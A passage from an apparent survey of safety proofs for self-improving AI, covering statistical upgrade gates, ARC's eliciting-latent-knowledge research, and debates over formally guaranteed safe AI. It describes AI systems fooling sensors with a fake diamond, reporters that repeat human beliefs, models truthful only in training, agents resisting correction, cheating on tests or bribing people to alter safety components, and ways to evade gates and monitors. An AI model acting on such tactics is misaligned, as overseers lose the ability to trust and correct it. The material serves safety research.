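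3. It reserves part of a lifetime error budget, for example 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for the *k*th test. It counts this part as spent even if the candidate fails.
4. It collects new data and accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved error level.

The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%. The proof adds up the chances of error as before, so the candidates may depend on all earlier results. But each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, and the measure must stay the same.

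The stricter levels increase the number of comparisons that later tests need, but only slowly. For scores between 0 and 1, a formula in the paper shows that about 9,500 paired comparisons are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of accepting a true gain of 0.05. The hundredth test needs about 20,000 and the ten-thousandth about 30,000. Small gains are a larger problem, because detecting a gain of 0.01 takes 25 times as many comparisons as detecting a gain of 0.05.

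However, Wu and colleagues prove that the gate accepts only finitely many changes if the strength of the evidence in every test has a fixed limit. This holds for every schedule with a finite sum, including those that escape Scrivens's theorem. The two results are consistent because, with bell curves, a single extreme result can provide arbitrarily strong evidence. The bound on acceptances has little practical use, since for tests with 512 observations, each either +1 or −1, it allows up to 2⁵¹² × 0.05 acceptances on average.

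### What the statistical gate achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues first let the system adjust a program for calculating integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When the system used a quick test on eight tasks to accept or reject each proposal, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the runs. With the full gate, it never accepted such a change, and the share of tasks solved at the end was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick test. The gate used about nine times as many evaluations as the quick test. An ordinary test with a 5% error level for each proposal also made no mistakes, and it used fewer evaluations than the gate.

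In simulations with artificial gains and losses, the lifetime budget reduced errors. At least one change was accepted by mistake in 0.15–0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the ordinary test. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of harmless changes that had no effect. The budget's stricter test also missed useful changes. When the larger improvements were worth only 0.10, it accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test.

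The only certified test on a learning system consisted of two attempts to improve an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points better on 25,000 images drawn for the test, so the gate accepted it. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but did slightly worse than its parent in the test, so the gate rejected it. An earlier version of the paper also reported acceptances on CIFAR-10, another image task, and LunarLander, a simulated landing. The revised version no longer counts these as certified, because its bounds do not establish an improvement.

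The guarantee limits how often the gate errs, but not how much damage an error does. Accepting a useless change uses as much of the error budget as accepting a disastrous one. The gate does prevent small permitted losses from adding up, because it requires strict improvement. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) with studying this problem, called "bio-creep", in medical software, where a regulator approves each update that is not much worse than the last. If each approved update may be one point worse, twenty of them can make the software twenty points worse even when every approval is correct under that rule.

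### An agent that learns to fit its own tests

Collecting new data for every test is expensive, and an agent that reuses old data may improve only on that data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (originally titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that change which rules they can learn.

Suppose the plant's agent uses the temperature to predict whether a pump will fail. It predicts failure when a polynomial in the temperature is positive, and it fits that polynomial to 20 past readings, all at different temperatures. Each upgrade raises the polynomial's degree by one. The best fit to the 20 readings never gets worse, so every upgrade looks harmless or useful. At degree 19, however, the agent can fit any pattern of failures perfectly, even a random one, so a perfect fit is no evidence that its next prediction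 will be right.

Learning theorists measure this flexibility with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* in one variable, it is *d* + 1. A set of rules is *learnable* if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal rule with high probability, whatever process generates the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

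The proof applies a classical theorem to this combined set. Limiting the rules available at any one time is not enough, because an agent that considers a single rule at a time has no flexibility at that moment, but if it can move to any other rule, it is in effect choosing from all of them. The paper's example of an agent certain to lose the guarantee assumes a utility function that directly rewards greater flexibility. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn successfully. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do well on new data even though worst-case theory does not guarantee it.

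*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent becomes hard to correct once it no longer generalises from a limited number of corrections, because people correct AI systems largely by giving them feedback to learn from.

Wang and colleagues propose a repair with two conditions. All the rules available after an upgrade must belong to a fixed set with a limited VC dimension, and the error rate on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. ε is the largest likely difference between the measured and true error rates of any rule in the set, and τ is the improvement the designer wants. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. The old and new measurements can each be wrong by up to 2 points, so the true error falls by at least 1 point.

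With this method, the risk does not grow with the number of upgrades. The estimate of ε covers every rule in the set at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation data without dividing up an error budget. However, the number of upgrades is limited. If the true error starts at 30% and the best rule in the set has an error of 10%, the gate can accept at most 20 upgrades. The designer must also fix the set before seeing the validation data, and all data must come from one unchanging source. The paper reports no experiments in its main text, and it leaves open how to measure the flexibility of a realistic agent that changes its code, tools and memory together.

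Both gates must stay outside the agent's control. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate may change. Wang and colleagues suggest adding another gate to check changes to their gate, but the added gate would need protection too, and they do not claim to have solved this problem.

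## Training an AI to report what it knows

A gate that no candidate can alter still relies on its sensors. If a new control program lets the plant's tank run dry and feeds a false reading to the level gauge, the gate records a success. But an AI that correctly predicts the false reading must have taken the tampering into account, so the information people need is in its calculations. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), working at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked how to train such an AI to tell people what it knows. Their results are counterexamples to particular training strategies, which leave open whether another strategy would work.

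### A vault, a camera and a diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery. An AI operates the machinery. Its main part is a *predictor*, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. People watch and rate predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

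Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. They would give a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake the same rating as a plan that protects it. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways to fool them.

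They propose to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With the reporter added, the system must still predict as well and cost about the same to train and run, because developers might otherwise leave the reporter out. Like Hibbard's agent, the reporter has to match human descriptions to structures in a learned model.

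### Two reporters with the same training score

The simplest strategy is to train the reporter on situations that people can judge with confidence. For example, a weak AI could run the vault and tamper with the camera only in obvious ways. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions truthfully will do the same for hard ones.

To find a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. After observing some of the variables, a reasoner can use the net to calculate the probability of each value the others might take. The people's net contains a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

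A *direct translator* calculates the variables people use from the variables the predictor uses. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports whether the diamond's location is in the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Label in training | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
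|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a crooked photograph over the camera and takes it | The photograph | No | No | No |
| The AI's plan replaces it with a perfect fake | The fake | None, since people cannot tell | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data cannot be used to tell them apart. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator does better because it copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues reject the strategy because nothing in it prevents training from producing the human simulator, though they do not claim that it would.

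### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game with two roles, which one person can also play alone:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a possible way for the predictor and the people to reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
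5. The builder can argue that the test case is implausible or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that the bad answer is clearly false, and that the model knows it is false. The fake diamond meets these conditions. The question is about a plain physical fact, the diamond is no longer in the room, and the predictor could foresee the video only by taking the replacement into account. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they avoid borderline cases. They also only sketch most counterexamples, on the understanding that the breaker can fill in any detail on request.

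Filling in the details of a counterexample can show that it is impossible. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes a failure story about an AI that predicts its data by simulating the world atom by atom. The story contradicts itself, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. Christiano then changes the story so that the AI uses a coarser model that is still unfamiliar to people. The strategy fails in the same way in this version, so he still rejects it.

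### Revised strategies and their counterexamples

In one revision, the person who operates the vault also labels the data. The operator tries to fool the people who watch the video, then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

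The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training but fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people more science until they understand such facts too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent. But people learn science in steps they understand, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters in whatever way improves its predictions. For some kinds of knowledge, training may be far cheaper. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. In that case, people taught on a similar budget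 would still not understand everything the predictor uses, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed people would miss tampering that relies on what they don't understand. This counterexample is weaker if developers are willing to pay much more for a truthful reporter.

Since better data may never separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues also tried penalising the human simulator for how it works. One way was to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs to find human concepts in the predictor. If the simulator takes up 10 megabytes and the translator 2, training that favours small reporters produces the translator. But the translator has to grow as the predictor's concepts become more remote from human ones, and the simulator doesn't. If the translator needs 50 megabytes, the same training produces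 the simulator.

The builder can also penalise reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor calculates that a robber takes the diamond before it calculates the rest of the video. The translator can answer as soon as the theft is certain, but the simulator needs the whole video, because a clue such as a tear in a fake screen might appear at the end.

The breaker imagines a robber who first alters the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has altered the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that he will take it. A reporter can therefore say "safe" and stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it stayed. If this shortcut ever saves work during training, training may produce a reporter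 that uses it.

None of the strategies in the 2021 report worked in every case, but some of the counterexamples are weaker than others. One strategy compares a reporter's answers across many situations, such as two nearly identical thefts, only one of which leaves visible evidence. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, but they call their argument "very far from watertight".

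### Why one counterexample is enough

Christiano and colleagues fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They therefore want a strategy that works no matter what the training produces. One possible failure, however unlikely, is enough to show that a strategy doesn't meet this standard.

The method is also fast. It is easier to think of one way a strategy could fail than to find out how large networks usually behave, and researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

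One objection is that real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues reply that capable systems will probably do something similar as part of their reasoning, and that it would be odd if a strategy worked for a messy predictor but failed for a simple one. This judgment could be wrong. For instance, if real networks always use concepts close to human ones, translation stays short and the complexity penalty might be enough. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

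The word "plausible" is also vague. Theorists who study the worst case of an ordinary algorithm can specify it exactly, for example as a particular network of points and lines. Christiano admits in *My research methodology* that nobody can specify a story about the world that completely. When a reader asked how he decides what is plausible, he said it is a matter of degree and he sees no need for a firm line. He compares this stage of the research to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions.

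Even if the search succeeds, Christiano expects at best convincing arguments for safety, and some years in which people look for a plausible failure without finding one, rather than a proof. Such a strategy would have the same kind of support as a cipher that people have long tried and failed to break. In the same post, he put the chance of finding such a strategy at 25–50%, based largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". In the report later that year, he gave about a 50% chance that the narrower problem of the reporter has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

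### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. In the first round it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. It gave prizes to proposals that dealt with all the counterexamples published by then, and then described new counterexamples. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

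One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Suppose two situations produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different answers. But a bad reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers vary without being true. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

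Another proposal, which resembles the chains of successors in self-improving designs, is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adapt the reporter a little each time. A truthful reporter may be easy to get for the first, simple predictor. After that, a small adjustment might keep the reporter truthful, while switching to human simulation would take a larger one. The counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second, different method of prediction. This method might contribute only 1% of the final prediction at first, so the predictor changes gradually. But the reporter needs a completely new translation for the new method, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The reporter would then be truthful about some of what the predictor knows and repeat human beliefs about the rest.

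When judging proposals, ARC considered how much a counterexample had to assume. Some proposals rewarded a reporter if a second AI found its answers useful. A bad reporter could defeat the simplest versions by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought this would nearly always be possible, and gave those versions honourable mentions. Versions that blocked such tricks won prizes, because a counterexample to them needed a further pessimistic assumption about how much information a reporter could hide in its choice among possible stories.

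The informal counterexamples also left room for disagreement. One contestant argued in the comments that ARC had grouped his proposal with dissimilar ones, and that the counterexample to those did not apply to his. ARC acknowledged that it might have misunderstood him, offered a different counterexample, and asked for a more precise description. After he gave one, ARC replied that the outcome still depended on details he had not specified.

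### Objections to the worst-case standard

After the contest, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd". He wrote that ARC was unlikely to settle for an easier version of the problem until it found a fundamental reason the full version is impossible. A critic replied that this approach rules out the most promising directions. Training data never fully determine what a model learns, so a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model.

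In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, who also works on tiling agents, keeps the game but drops the requirement that a strategy work in every case. He regards the players as partners, with the builder trying not to discard good plans and the breaker trying not to accept bad ones. The builder may claim that a plan will probably work, rather than certainly, if the builder states the assumptions behind the probability. Suppose a plan fails only if a set of coins all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of failure is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the outcome would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore it. Demski adds that an unlikely counterexample still matters if it suggests many similar ones, because together they may be likely.

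The commenter TurnTrout objected that the game leads researchers to abandon simple proposals over speculative dangers and look for contorted ones that avoid those dangers. His example is an AI that learns first by imitating data and then by receiving rewards for approaching diamonds. A breaker may say that the AI could learn to pursue the reward signal instead of diamonds. TurnTrout thinks this depends on which concepts the network already has when the rewards begin, and that experiments could help to find out, but a researcher who rejects the proposal on paper never runs them.

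Demski answered that the builder's next move can be an experiment. He admitted that he is biased against relying on experiments, because he does not see how to generalise confidently from present networks to far more capable ones. TurnTrout accepted that his complaint was about the game as he remembered people playing it, not about the ideal version.

His complaint partly applies to the 2021 report. Christiano and colleagues showed that the simplest strategy could produce a human simulator, but not that it does, and they wrote that researchers had not thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches. Experiments can show which reporter a network learns today. They are weaker evidence about systems that know things their testers do not, because the testers then have no correct answers to compare with the reporter's. Christiano also never proposed to replace experiments. *My research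 methodology* recommends doing theory and applied work at the same time, and in it he gives perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter.

### From counterexamples to explanations

In its later research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for a way to tell the two reporters apart by why they give their answers. After the contest, ARC published a paper on the "presumption of independence", the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, and called formalising it central to its approach. It later described its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, with formal verification, which is mathematical proof about programs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that a newer idea, the Matching Sampling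 Principle, has produced many concrete technical problems. The principle requires a method that estimates a network's behaviour from its internal structure to be at least as efficient as running the network on sample inputs.

Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to explain why a network performs well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train against any predicted bad behaviour. For example, the explanation might reveal that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. In the vault, it could show whether a reporter says "yes" because the diamond is there or because a person would think so.

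The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has an explanation of this kind, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, since mathematicians and physicists nearly always find an explanation eventually. He gives the second less than even odds. Overall, he estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

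Christiano presents the research as a backup in case existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the probability of that failure at 20–30%. Unlike the search for a strategy that nobody can break, the new plan rests on claims that experiments can refute. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

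## Which proofs are feasible for systems that improve themselves

The seven designs rest on different assumptions, and each repair involves a tradeoff. The second column of the table lists the assumption that each main result depends on most.

| Design | Assumption that carries the weight | Kind of result | Repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that can rewrite its own goals | The agent scores the future by the utility function it will have then | Counterexample | Score the future by the present utility function | The agent resists its designers' corrections |
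| The Gödel machine | The axioms are true, and the machine can find proofs of useful rewrites | Guarantee under assumptions | Replace proofs with tests | The theorem no longer applies, and the system can cheat on the tests |
| Successors that must trust each other's proofs | The successor uses the same formal system, and the parent does not predict its actions | Impossibility theorem | Weaker formal systems, a hidden number of steps, or probabilities | Trust runs out, the number has no clear meaning, or the assurance comes only in the long run |
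| The shutdown button | The agent maximises one combined utility function | Counterexamples, then theorems about a class of preferences | Leave gaps in the agent's preferences, or reward it for waiting for approval | Training the gaps is an open problem, and waiting requires people to judge every proposal |
| Automatic approval of upgrades | The gate must judge programs of every kind | Impossibility theorem | Limit the running time | The true score can fall while the measured score rises |
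| Errors that add up over many upgrades | Safe and unsafe changes can look the same to the gate | Impossibility theorem for many risk schedules | Divide a fixed error budget among tests on new data | The tests need more data and miss small improvements |
| Training an AI to report what it knows | The strategy must work whatever the training produces | Informal counterexamples | Explain why the network gives its answers | The explanation may cost far more than the training |

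The agent that rewrites its own goals fails because of one formula, so a designer can change the formula and keep the requirement. The automatic gate fails because its requirement covers every possible program, so a better-designed gate would fail too. A designer faced with this kind of impossibility theorem has to weaken the requirement, for example by judging only what a program does within a time limit.

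### What each kind of proof needs

| Kind of proof | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | An exact description of the design, and one case | The chess program that gives itself a perfect score |
| Impossibility over a class | A definition that covers every design in the class | No gate for programs in general is both sound and complete |
| Guarantee for an idealised agent | Assumptions about how the agent reasons | A realistic agent that starts out optimal stays optimal |
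| Check of a restricted update | A limit on what may change, and a requirement that a machine can check | Proved for programs with time limits; for a network of seven billion parameters, calculated bounds leave room for about two training steps |
| Statistical bound | New data for each test that resemble the system's later use | One certified upgrade of an image classifier |
| Proof about a neural network's effects in the world | A true model of the world, and a specification of harm | None known |

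The demands mostly grow from top to bottom. The statistical bound is an exception, because a tester doesn't need to understand how the image classifier works, as long as the test images resemble the ones it will be given later.

A counterexample to an idealised design is also more useful to a designer than a guarantee for one. If a design fails even with unlimited computing time and perfect knowledge, there is little reason to expect a weaker version with the same flaw to do better. A guarantee for the idealised agent may fail once the agent makes small mistakes, as the guarantee for the realistic agent did.

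### A conditional guarantee of stable goals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, offers a guarantee for systems whose goals may change. He gives the system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals change. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time *t*, N the time between two comparisons, and *d* a measure of how far apart two sets of goals are. The metagoal is to make each change smaller than the last by some factor *c* below 1:

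d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)).

Suppose the agent in the water plant aims to keep the level at 50 cm, and its first change moves this target by 1 cm. If *c* is one half, the later changes are less than ½ cm, ¼ cm and so on, and the target never moves more than 2 cm in total. If *c* is 0.9, it can move almost 10 cm, and if *c* is 0.99, almost a metre. The changes shrink towards zero in every case, but the target may end up far from where it began.

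Random events also disturb the goals of real systems. Goertzel therefore describes the whole system, including its goals, by a probability distribution over its possible states. An operator F turns the distribution for one period into the distribution for the next. Suppose F brings any two distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor. Then, by the *contraction mapping theorem*, exactly one distribution stays the same under F, and the system's distribution approaches it from any starting point. Once the distribution has settled, the system's goals still fluctuate, but their probabilities no longer change.

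The theorem can support a claim that goals settle down from any starting point, but a designer who wants to preserve a particular goal needs a different argument. Suppose one copy of the agent starts with a target of 50 cm and another with 20 cm. If F meets the theorem's condition, both copies end up with the same distribution of targets, so the designer's original choice has no lasting effect. If each copy stays near its own target, the theorem does not apply.

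Goertzel presents his proofs as rough sketches. In his simplest version, the system cannot change the metagoal or the measure of distance, and later versions let both change gradually. He prefers metagoals to fixed safety components because he expects advanced systems to get around anything fixed, for example by bribing people to alter it. The same objection applies to a fixed gate, because a proof about the gate's code does not cover an operator who replaces the gate.

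### Why failure is usually easier to prove than safety

A proof that a design is safe must cover every case within the requirement, while a proof that it fails needs only one. A critic can also choose the simplest case in which the flaw appears. Soares and colleagues used an example with only a coin and a mechanical arm to refute a utility function meant for far more complex agents. A defence of that function would have had to cover those agents too.

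Success becomes easier to prove than failure when the requirement is that something must eventually happen. If the agent must replace a worn seal some day, one replacement proves that it succeeded, but idle days can't prove that it failed, because it could still replace the seal later. Similarly, running a program can prove that it responds to a stop signal, but not that it never will.

A designer can also make safety easy to prove by limiting what the proof has to cover, as with the fixed routine that handles every stop signal before the plant's control programs do. Proving failure can be hard when a design has a flaw but nobody knows where it is. The flaw in the encryption scheme SIKE, for example, went unnoticed for eleven years.

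### Rabin's proof and the attack outside it

A correct proof of safety covers only the dangers included in its model. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) illustrates this with an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Its public key is a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. The owner of the key decrypts the result by finding its square roots, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

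Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt without the primes can also find them. An attacker with a method for doing so would pick a number *r*, encrypt it, and apply the method to the result. Most encrypted numbers have four square roots, and the method's input is the same whichever one the attacker picked. For example, let *n* be 77 and *r* be 10. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The square roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the method returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it returns 32, the difference is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. The other two roots don't give a factor, so the attacker tries again with another *r*. Since people believe that factoring a large *n* is infeasible, they also believe that no such method exists.

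Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner into decrypting a text of the attacker's choice. The owner then does what the hypothetical method does in Rabin's proof, and each answer has an even chance of revealing the primes. Rabin's theorem remains true because it concerns an attacker who has only the public key and the encrypted message, without the owner's help.

MIRI gives further examples. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA scheme in 1998 by studying the error messages it sent back, and other attackers have used measurements of a computer's power consumption. In 2007, researchers published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and another group broke it two years later because the proof contained a mistake. A proof checker would probably have caught that mistake, but it would have accepted Rabin's proof, which contains no mistakes.

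Proof still has an advantage over testing for long chains of upgrades. In a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky observed that in a consistent system, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps do not each add an independent chance of failure. Tests do add such chances, so a designer who relies on them needs an error budget. However, a false axiom can affect every upgrade at once.

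### The case for proving safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality or beyond. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Under their proposal, people would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI systems would discover algorithms, write them as ordinary programs, and prove that the programs meet the specifications. Hardware would run only programs that come with a valid proof.

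The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of code. People therefore do not have to trust the AI that found the proof. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This result limits how quickly answers can be found, but it does not settle whether designers can restrict themselves to cases that have short proofs.

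Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs in use will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would discover an algorithm, and an ordinary program implementing it would then replace the network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a small example. An automated tool extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and wrote it in Python. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data. The standard example of formal proof for a larger program written by people is seL4, the core of an operating system. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it took "gargantuan effort".

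Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Omohundro has also argued that the theorem supplies a formal proof of any safety property that actually holds for a system, but a property can hold for that system without holding in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Suppose the plant's tank never overflows because its overflow valve opens within one second, but the axioms do not specify how fast the valve opens. The axioms then also fit a plant whose valve takes ten seconds and whose tank floods, so they do not prove that the real tank is safe. An engineer can add the opening time as an axiom, but must first find out that it is correct, and the theorem does not help with that.

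Even perfect knowledge of a program is not always enough to prove it safe. In the example from the Gödel machine, a program never closes the plant because a search through all the whole numbers never succeeds, but this cannot be proved from the axioms. This is consistent with the completeness theorem, because the axioms also hold in some unusual structures with extra "numbers", larger than all the ordinary ones, on which the search succeeds. A stronger system can prove this program safe, but there is a similar program that it cannot prove safe.

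Omohundro's claim holds for a machine that the axioms describe completely and that runs for a limited time, since a record of the run is a proof. A machine with a finite memory must also repeat itself eventually, so claims about its whole future are provable in principle. But 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the proof may be too long to write down. Omohundro also claims, in the discussion below Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. The completeness theorem therefore gives this further claim little support. His advice to design systems so that they have short proofs does not depend on the theorem and is also the best answer to undecidability.

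### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, defines a broader family of approaches. In co-author Nora Ammann's summary, the AI does not act on the world directly. A *world model* predicts what each of the AI's outputs would cause, a safety specification states which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both.

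Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of rules that such a proof needs. His main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the craft would land or that a transistor would not break. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He wrote that, as of 2024, no engineered system had a proof about its behaviour in the physical world.

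Dickson thinks the gap is much wider for more complex threats. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to come with proofs of safety. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating all of the human body's cells, about 36 trillion, over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly compared demanding such proofs to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

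Ammann replies that the model has to be true but not exact. For example, a proof can rely on a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For a virus, she proposes checking every protein it can make against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check is sound but not complete, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

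This answers the objection about simulating whole bodies, but it assumes that the virus has to enter cells by itself. Dickson had mentioned that someone could insert a harmful sequence into a cell's DNA with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. A proof based on Ammann's check would not cover that, just as Rabin's proof did not cover an attacker who had the owner's help. Omohundro's narrower reply is to have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, and to prove only that the machine makes nothing else. That is far more feasible because the proof no longer depends on biology, but the safety of the sequences then depends on the board's judgment.

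Dickson also says the advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe calls this inaccurate, since the specification can state a probability of harm. Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Such a bound is still a statement about the model, so it does not show whether the model is true.

One of Ammann's proposals suits systems that keep changing. It combines an unverified advanced controller with a simple, verified backup. Suppose the rim of the plant's tank is at 100 cm, the water rises by at most 3 cm a minute, and the backup needs two minutes to shut the inlet. The backup can then prevent a flood from any level up to 94 cm. A switch leaves the advanced controller in charge for another minute only if the level is at most 91 cm. After that minute, the level is at most 94 cm, so the backup can still take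 over and the tank never overflows, whatever the advanced controller does.

The proof makes no assumption about how the advanced controller works, so it covers every later version, including those the AI writes itself. It assumes that the 3 cm figure is right, that the level sensor is accurate, and that the controller cannot alter the switch or the backup. It rules out only floods, so the controller could still let the tank run dry.

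Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer mode if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. A monitor is still useful when the guarantee depends on a model, because it can reveal that the model is wrong, although it may do so too late if the first error is the harmful one. Another commenter, who works on the approach, called the word "guaranteed" a misnomer.

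Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the 2024 paper and turned down an offer to be a co-author. He complained that advocates have closed, well-understood domains in mind when they argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI when they argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects should serve as tests.

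The two sides partly agree. Dickson accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier to find, and he recommends verifying the code of critical systems. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. She also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason formally about the parameters of a large model, and says that the approach does not try to. If AI companies continue to build each successor by training a large network, proofs of this kind will cover the software and machinery around the network but not the network itself.

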